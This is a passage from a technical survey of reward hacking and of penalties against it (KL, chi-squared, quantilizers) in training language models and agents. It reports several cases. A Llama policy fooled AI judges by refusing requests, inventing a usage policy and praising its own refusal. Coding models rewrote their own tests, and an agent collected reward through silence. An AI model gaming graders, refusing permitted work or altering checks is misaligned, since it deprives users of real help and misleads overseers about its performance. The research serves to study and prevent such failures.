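The proof gives two limits on the gain in true reward, and the smaller one applies. The limit from distance comes from applying the inequality that bounded the grader's average error to the true reward. For any positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A KL budget of $K$ therefore limits both the gain and the grader's average error in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

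The data limit the possible gain because they cover only so many responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data provide no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, and the expected value of that maximum is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

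Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits. They rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n with $n=e^K$, and its gain is within a constant factor of the upper limit.

Under this law, the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6, which would double the budget and raise the attainable gain by about 40%. The law can't be used to set the budget in nats, since that depends on how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. It also doesn't explain the fall in gold reward, which comes from the mistakes of real reward models. The proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of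 the comparisons, and with such a proxy extra distance neither helps nor hurts.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results were similar when they reweighted the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the best penalized policy. Adding enough noise to flip a third of the labels weakened the fit only slightly.

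This is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact law. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, almost as much as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The experiment related peak gain to $M$ but did not directly test how the best $K$ changes with $M$. It also trained no policies, and reinforcement learning uses KL very differently from best-of-n.

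### Recent training runs with and without a penalty

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports a case in which the penalty clearly failed. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. Every policy trained with a direct-scoring judge eventually hacked it, getting high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

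The researchers then tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest direct-scoring judge, which had 14 billion parameters. The policy hacked the judge in much the same way at every weight. Before the policy was trained, the judge had agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this offered little protection.

The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests one reason the penalty didn't stop the hacking. The researchers trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in score by the scores' standard deviation. At a penalty weight of 0.1, if one answer scores one standard deviation higher than another, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training only approximates the formula, but even the heaviest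 penalty tested may have been too light to prevent exploits. A much heavier one might have stopped the hacking, but it might also have prevented most of the learning.

Policies trained with the judges that reasoned first also scored very well with the gold judge. But when the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to fool both judges, which shows that a gold reward can also be hacked. The model refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. The same trick worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different AI judge, where the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. These runs had no KL penalty, and the sweep of penalty weights covered only the direct-scoring judge, so the results don't show whether a penalty would have kept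 the policy from learning this trick.

The penalty did much better in some experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen models on school math problems and on general instructions. Either an AI judge or a fixed rule checked the math answers, and a reward model scored the answers to general instructions. The table gives accuracy on the math problems and, for general instructions, the share of answers that another AI model preferred to a reference answer.

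| Task and grader | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

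With an AI judge and no penalty, the larger math model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Some policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The penalty prevented that collapse. With a fixed rule, which is much harder to fool, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength on the instruction task and also stopped those runs early. A penalty that only slows a policy's approach to an exploit can look successful in a short run and useless in a long one.

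The last column shows the researchers' alternative, which penalizes how steeply the score changes around the current policy (the size of its gradient) instead of the policy's distance from the starting model. They argue that exploits are often at sharp peaks, where a small change to the model would lose most of the reward. The method did best in every comparison in the table, though it could fail with a grader that consistently rewards a broad class of wrong answers.

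They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each reset lets the policy multiply its odds by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so in theory $i$ rounds lead to the same best policy as a single round with the smaller penalty coefficient $\beta/i$. In practice, a small summarization model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty, and no smaller fixed penalty matched the resets. Two policies at the same distance from the starting model can therefore differ in quality, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw in their setup. For the larger of two Qwen models, however, resets and a fixed penalty gave almost equal results.

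Li and colleagues found a case where the penalty preserved cheating that training would otherwise have removed. They taught a tiny model 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. The formula for $\pi^*$ treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty made that answer rarer, because training on the other problems discouraged it. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought cheating back to its original level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

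The opposite happened when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. At a higher learning rate, training without a penalty raised the average share of wrong answers among the accepted ones by 60 percentage points, so staying near the reference model would have been better. The model was far smaller than any real language model, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its training data, but the experiment shows that a penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

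### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

Reasoning models learn largely from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and code. According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work on such tasks has generally removed the KL penalty. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples from 2025, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty to make training more stable.

A rule that compares a final answer with the known solution stays reliable further from the starting model than a reward model does, because it works the same way however the model reached the answer, while a reward model may score unfamiliar outputs wrongly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that models can be optimized for much longer against checkable rewards than against reward models built on preferences. When they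 trained on a preference model alone, for clinical counseling and creative writing, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

Another reason is that a per-token penalty adds up over long reasoning. If a policy differs from its reference model by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the difference over a 10,000-token answer is 100 nats. At 0.01 per nat, the penalty is 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer.

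A strong KL penalty also holds back the rarest successes most. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy raises a solution that the reference model finds once in 100 attempts to 99.6% of outputs, but raises one found once in a million attempts to only about 2%. The penalty holds back rare exploits just as strongly, as intended, but it also hinders developers who want a model to solve problems that its predecessor almost never solved.

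Training without a penalty still has drawbacks when the grader is a simple rule. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder math problems and grouped the test questions by how well the model did on them at the start of training. Without any regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%. Checkable tasks can also have loopholes, like the one coding models exploited by rewriting their own tests.

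## Errors that a distance penalty lets through

A policy can stay within a small KL divergence of its reference model and still do badly. Some exploits earn so much reward that the policy needs them only rarely, and others earn the same reward as doing the task properly. Over a long task, many small changes in behavior can add up to a bad outcome. The reference model can also poorly predict what people would do in an unfamiliar situation.

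### Rare errors with enormous scores

The inequality that limited the grader's average error gives no limit when the error is heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. They prove that if the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then no KL budget, however small, limits the mean proxy score. For any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has a mean proxy score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\varepsilon$.

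To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the chance of a score above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold alone. Every score above $t$ is worth at least $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$. The distance is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the distance shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and the policy aims to gain at least 10 points ($c=10$):

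| Threshold $t$ | Chance of a larger error, before | After | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 |

The actual gain is about 20 points, because errors above $t$ average $2t$ in this distribution. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, gaining 10 points would take at least 7.6 nats.

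The result carries over to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and for any reweighting of finished answers there is a policy that produces it. If true quality is light-tailed, the proxy score rises without limit while true quality barely improves, because the policy stays so close to the reference model. In the formula for the best penalized policy, the sum $Z$ is infinite, so no best policy exists.

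Kwa and colleagues expect a hard KL limit to do badly too. Once a policy reaches the limit, it can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice ordinary quality to stay within the limit. The problem also occurs without KL. If a designer accepts only outputs that score above a threshold, and the error in the score is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to what it was with no threshold.

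Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit if the score is true quality $V$ plus an independent error $X$, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, so training raises quality just as it would if there were no error. For example, if both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the proxy score rises by 4 and quality by 2, at a distance of 4 nats, half of which comes from raising the error.

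Experiments can partly settle which case applies to real reward models. A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed, but they can look heavy-tailed over the range that training reaches. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also close to normal, but the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

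Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write that sequence. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to have the kind of tail that leads to the failure the theorem describes, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

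The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. If the errors of real reward models were light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimization shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. They show that a little dependence is enough, using the example of a grader that is right on average at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on outputs of ordinary quality (between −1 and 1) and are zero on all others. A score of 10 is vastly more likely to come from an ordinary output with an error of 9 or more than from an output with a quality of 10. Selecting strongly for high scores from this grader therefore finds outputs with a quality of at most 1.

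Bounding the reward is a simple way to rule out heavy tails, but a bounded grader can still give an exploit the maximum score.

### Exploits that score the same as honest work

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the odds between two outputs under the best penalized policy as

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

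When the scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and $\beta$ drops out. This is why cheats made up the same share of passing programs at every penalty strength in the earlier coding example. If 10% of the reference model's accepted answers are hacks, the share stays at 10% however strong the penalty is.

This property protects the designers if the reference model rarely hacks. Without a penalty, every policy that produces only accepted answers earns the same score, even one that produces only hacks, so the score does not steer training away from hacks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to settle on a few of many equally good outcomes to maximizing the average score. A KL penalty counters that tendency only if developers tune it carefully.

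The same property preserves a fault that the reference model already has. If half of its accepted answers are hacks, changing $\beta$ won't lower that share. Scoring hacks even slightly lower than honest answers will. The table shows how the share of accepted answers that are hacks changes from 10% when the grader scores hacks slightly lower or higher than honest answers.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Hacks score 0.1 less | Equal scores | Hacks score 0.1 more |
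|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.07% | 10% | 94% |

A weak distance penalty amplifies small differences in the grader's scores, so if the grader scores hacks even slightly above legitimate solutions, hacks can come to dominate the model's outputs. A designer who can detect hacks only some of the time may therefore gain more by deducting a little for suspected hacks than by adjusting the penalty's strength, $\beta$. This describes the optimum for a single prompt. In a real model, the mix of hacks and legitimate solutions can also drift because all prompts share the same weights.

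Researchers who want varied outputs see the same formula as a defect, because a correct solution that the reference model rarely finds stays rare compared with an equally correct one that it finds often. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the regularized objective itself causes the loss of variety. They rescale the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to every high-scoring region, which improved both variety and performance in language models and in models that design molecules. If the grader can be fooled, this method could also make a rare exploit common, because an exploit that gets full marks counts as a high-scoring region.

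### Small changes that add up over a long task

A chatbot's answer is a single output, and the penalty can directly compare its probability under the policy and the reference model. An agent that controls a machine or uses software makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Penalties for such agents often average the divergence over the steps, and that average can be small even when where the agent ends up has changed a lot.

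A controller might give a unit of medicine with probability 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps. If a trained policy lowers that probability to 0.45, its divergence from the original is only 0.005 nats per step, but the patient gets about 450 units instead of 500. The original controller would give 450 units or fewer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found an error of this kind in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true objective was the patient's health, while the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy's doses were only slightly smaller than the reference model's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities, at any scale, can guarantee that a better penalized score means a better result on the true objective.

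Their remedy is to compare the situations the two policies reach. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between these shares:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself (minus 1). Chi-squared is therefore far more sensitive to anything the reference model almost never does. In the heavy-tail example, raising the probability of an event from one in a trillion to 1 in 100,000 gave a KL divergence of 0.00015. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 and stays there however high the threshold goes.

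The guarantee depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward across the states and actions that the reference model visits. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference model, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference model. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

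The proof starts by standardizing both rewards and subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how often the policy visits each state can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\rho\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound. If $\chi^2$ is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the guaranteed true gain is about 0.38 at a correlation of 0.8, but only about 0.07 at a correlation of 0.5.

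The bound covers only policies that stick to things the reference model sometimes does, and designers usually have to guess the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero, so the penalty that prevents harm also prevents improvement.

They tested several penalties in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. For chatbots, comparing states is equivalent to comparing outputs, so the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or chi-squared.

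| Setting | Reference model | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

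Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the unpenalized policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The new penalty did best in every row, though for the chatbot the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In glucose control, most of the improvement came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on states and actions already reached −48.9. In the tomato grid, that penalty reached only 6.86, so the switch from KL to chi-squared mattered more.

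Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each method at its best penalty strength, so they show what each penalty can achieve when well tuned. The best strength was judged by the true reward, which designers wouldn't have in practice. Nobody can compute the chi-squared divergence directly in such settings, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimated the divergence from its output.

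That estimate turned out to be a weak point. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the second network had too little training, so the policy still visited states that the reference model never reached, exactly where the bound says nothing. More training for the network greatly reduced those visits. They also work out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, which gives a tighter bound:

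$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\rho\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

With the numbers used above and a correlation of 0.8, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.38. Policies trained to maximize it had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier method, as expected, since they were optimized for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng describe them only as competitive on the true reward.

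### A weak anchor in unfamiliar situations

All these penalties rely on the reference model behaving acceptably. A language model's reference is usually a predictor of human text, possibly with some further training, and a predictor can assign probability to things that people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the reference a weak constraint specifically in new situations.

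Suppose people never take some action, but the training data don't rule it out, so the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the predictor takes the action 1% of the time, which puts it at distance zero from the predictor but at infinite distance from the people. Training on human data keeps people's behavior likely under the predictor, but the predictor can still give some probability to actions people never take.

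Their theorem is about an idealized predictor that gives every possible program a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits. Any program that predicts people well can be modified to start maximizing the reward once some event has occurred. If that event has never happened, both programs fit the past equally well. If the modification adds $\Delta$ bits, the modified program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. A policy that switches to maximizing the reward when the event occurs is therefore within $\Delta\log 2$ nats of the predictor, or about 14 nats for a 20-bit addition.

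This distance does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral was both the reference model and the student. The agent was rewarded according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

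The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half marks, so the agent kept collecting reward while both sides stayed silent. The first few silent turns used most of the distance budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average distance per token did not prevent it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

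A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a 1-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between their theory and their experiment. No real model is the theory's idealized predictor. Silence is also simple whether or not it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple. The experiment does show that a policy can switch to a simple, inhuman pattern and incur only a small, one-time KL penalty. A defender of the KL penalty could reply that the reference model is at fault and the measure of distance is sound, and Cohen and colleagues partly agree. With a perfectly trustworthy reference model, a KL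 limit rules out anything that model would never do, while a limit on total variation (the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes) does not.

They propose a more cautious anchor, which keeps a set of plausible models of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0, the anchor gives it 0. As long as the set includes the correct model, a policy within $K$ nats of this anchor is also within $K$ nats of real human behavior. The anchor's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an anchor for a language model, and it would also keep the agent from doing useful things that no person would do.

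### Penalties only where the grader is in doubt

A uniform penalty applies equally to outputs the grader scores correctly and those it gets wrong. When training image generators, He et al. penalize only doubtful outputs. They compare each image's rank under the grader with its average rank under two other reward models, and treat the image as suspect if the grader ranks it much higher. They penalize roughly the most suspect 10% and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy.

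The table shows results from two tasks, writing legible text in an image and following instructions about objects and their positions. The outside score comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training or in choosing which images to penalize.

| Training method | Text: proxy | Text: outside score | Objects: proxy | Objects: outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
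| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective KL with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same plus a reward for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

He and colleagues present the selective method as a way to avoid reward hacking without slowing training. It matched the proxy scores of training without a penalty and prevented much of the damage. But the uniform penalty still gave the best outside score on both tasks, and on the object task both selective versions ended below the untrained model. Part of the selective method's apparent advantage therefore comes from trading overall quality for a higher proxy score.

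The selective method has a clearer advantage on behavior that the reference model lacks. A model trained with the full method on images of one to nine objects drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, up from 1% before training. The rate was 28% without a penalty and 27% or 9% with uniform penalties, depending on their strength. The method can't catch an exploit that all three reward models wrongly reward, because their rankings then agree.

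Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the reward model's internal representations to identify doubtful outputs. They train the reward model to keep only the information that predicts human preferences, then measure how far each answer's representation lies from those of the reference model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers. Penalizing outliers leaves the policy free to change its wording, which a token-by-token KL penalty discourages. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new reward model gave better results with this penalty than without it. The penalty would miss an exploit whose representation is close to those of the reference model's answers.

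Recontextualization changes the prompts instead of measuring distance. The model first answers a prompt, such as "be honest to the user", that discourages some kind of misbehavior. Training then reinforces the answer as if the prompt had been neutral, or had even asked for a lie. Training never rewards the model for misbehaving after it was told not to, and the model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehavior.

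An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared recontextualization with a KL penalty, using a reward that favored lies unless a detector caught them. When the detector caught 70% of lies, ordinary training made the model lie much more. A strong enough KL penalty prevented this but also limited the improvement in reward. Recontextualization kept lies infrequent and achieved a higher true reward. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut lying from 11.2% to 4.4% of answers, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%, with a slightly lower true reward.

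## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary behavior

A KL penalty limits how much probabilities change on average, so it can let a few outputs become vastly more likely. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behavior instead of looking for the highest possible score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper.

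### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers start with ordinary behavior that they trust on the whole, and describe it with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action. The distribution could come from records of what people do, or from the reference model. The designers rank the actions by proxy score and choose a fraction $q$. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. With $q=1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, its choices narrow to the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability in the base distribution.

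MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. If the base is the trades that human traders make, a 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the most profitable 1% of those trades.

A developer can draw $N$ outputs from a language model, rank them, and pick one of the top $k$ at random, which makes $q=k/N$. Best-of-n is the case where $k=1$.

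### The limit on hidden harm

An action $a$ has probability $D(a)$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ under the quantilizer. Actions above the cutoff have $Q(a)=D(a)/q$, and actions below it have $Q(a)=0$. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most $D(a)/q$. So no action is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. If people make a certain trade one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes it at most one time in ten thousand.

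Now let $C(a)\ge0$ be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Its average under the quantilizer satisfies

$$E_Q[C]=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,C(a)=\frac{E_D[C]}{q}$$

If ordinary trades do $1 of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's trades do at most $100 on average. The worst case occurs when all the hidden damage comes from the most profitable 1% of trades, which are the ones the quantilizer samples from. The designers don't need to know which trades are harmful for this limit to hold.

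The bound also holds when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, as long as the average hidden harm under the base distribution is finite. A quantilizer uses scores only to rank actions, so it multiplies the probability of an exploit that scores a billion by the same factor as that of an action just above the cutoff.

### Comparison with best-of-n and a KL budget

Best-of-n can return an output $a$ only if it appears among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times $D(a)$, its chance of appearing in a single draw. So best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. If we instead pick from the top $k$ of $N$ draws, the output appears $N\,D(a)$ times on average and each copy has at most a $1/k$ chance of selection, so no output becomes more than $N/k$ times as likely.

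| Method | KL in nats | Average percentile of the chosen output | Largest possible increase in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 99.0 | 100-fold |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 4.6 | 99.5 | 100-fold |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.027$ | 3.6 | 98.7 | 37-fold |

The quantilizer chooses higher-scoring outputs than best-of-n when both have the same limit on each output's probability. If they have the same KL divergence instead, best-of-n chooses slightly higher-scoring outputs but can make some of them far more likely.

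A KL budget alone allows much larger increases in an action's probability than a quantilizer does. With a budget of 4.6 nats, the KL divergence of a 0.01-quantilizer from its base distribution, a policy could take a one-in-a-million action 38% of the time.

### Long tasks

The limit loosens with each step if an agent quantilizes steps separately, because a sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times more likely. Suppose an agent could destroy a company's backups only by taking three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. Under ordinary behavior, this would happen once in a million tasks. If each of the three actions scored well, an agent that applied $q=0.01$ at every step could destroy the backups every time. If it instead ranked complete sequences and sampled from the top 1% of them, it would do so at most once in 10,000 tasks.

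A milder $q$ doesn't prevent the problem over many steps. The controller from the earlier example gives a unit of medicine with probability 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps. If the proxy favors lower doses, quantilizing each step with $q=0.9$ lowers that probability to 0.44, and the patient gets about 444 units instead of 500. Quantilizing complete runs with $q=0.1$, a much stronger setting, would still produce totals of 450 or fewer in less than 1 run in 100.

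Quantilizing each step separately is safer when the steps are independent and the total harm is the sum of each step's harm. If a trader's small daily trades don't affect one another, the average hidden harm of each trade is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution, and the same bound holds for the total.

Quantilizing whole trajectories is harder because the agent has to generate and score about $1/q$ complete plans before its first action, which requires a simulator or accurate predictions. Quantilizing this way also leaves little room for improvement at each step, since a 100-fold limit has to cover the whole task.

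### When the guarantee holds

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better tradeoff between proxy score and worst-case hidden harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof and identifies its assumptions.

Suppose a method makes one action $t$ times likelier than the base does. If all the hidden harm comes from that action, the method's average harm is $t$ times the base's, so its worst case is at least that bad. Among methods that keep $t$ at or below $1/q$ for every action, a quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. If a method takes an action the base never takes, its hidden harm has no limit, because the base's behavior provides no evidence about that action.

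Carey writes the true objective as $U^*(a)=U(a)+I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy and $I$ is everything the proxy leaves out. The guarantee needs two conditions. The demonstrations that make up the base have to reveal enough about the hidden part, so that its average under the base is no lower than some known $-k$. The hidden part also can't exceed some limit $c$ for any action. Then

$$E_Q[U^*]\;\ge\;E_Q[U]-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

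If the proxy never understates performance, $c$ is zero and the last term disappears. Plain imitation guarantees $E_D[U]-k$, so a quantilizer has a better guarantee only if it raises the proxy by more than $k(1/q-1)$, which is $9k$ for $q=0.1$ and $99k$ for $q=0.01$. Few proxies can rise that much when ordinary behavior already does substantial hidden harm.

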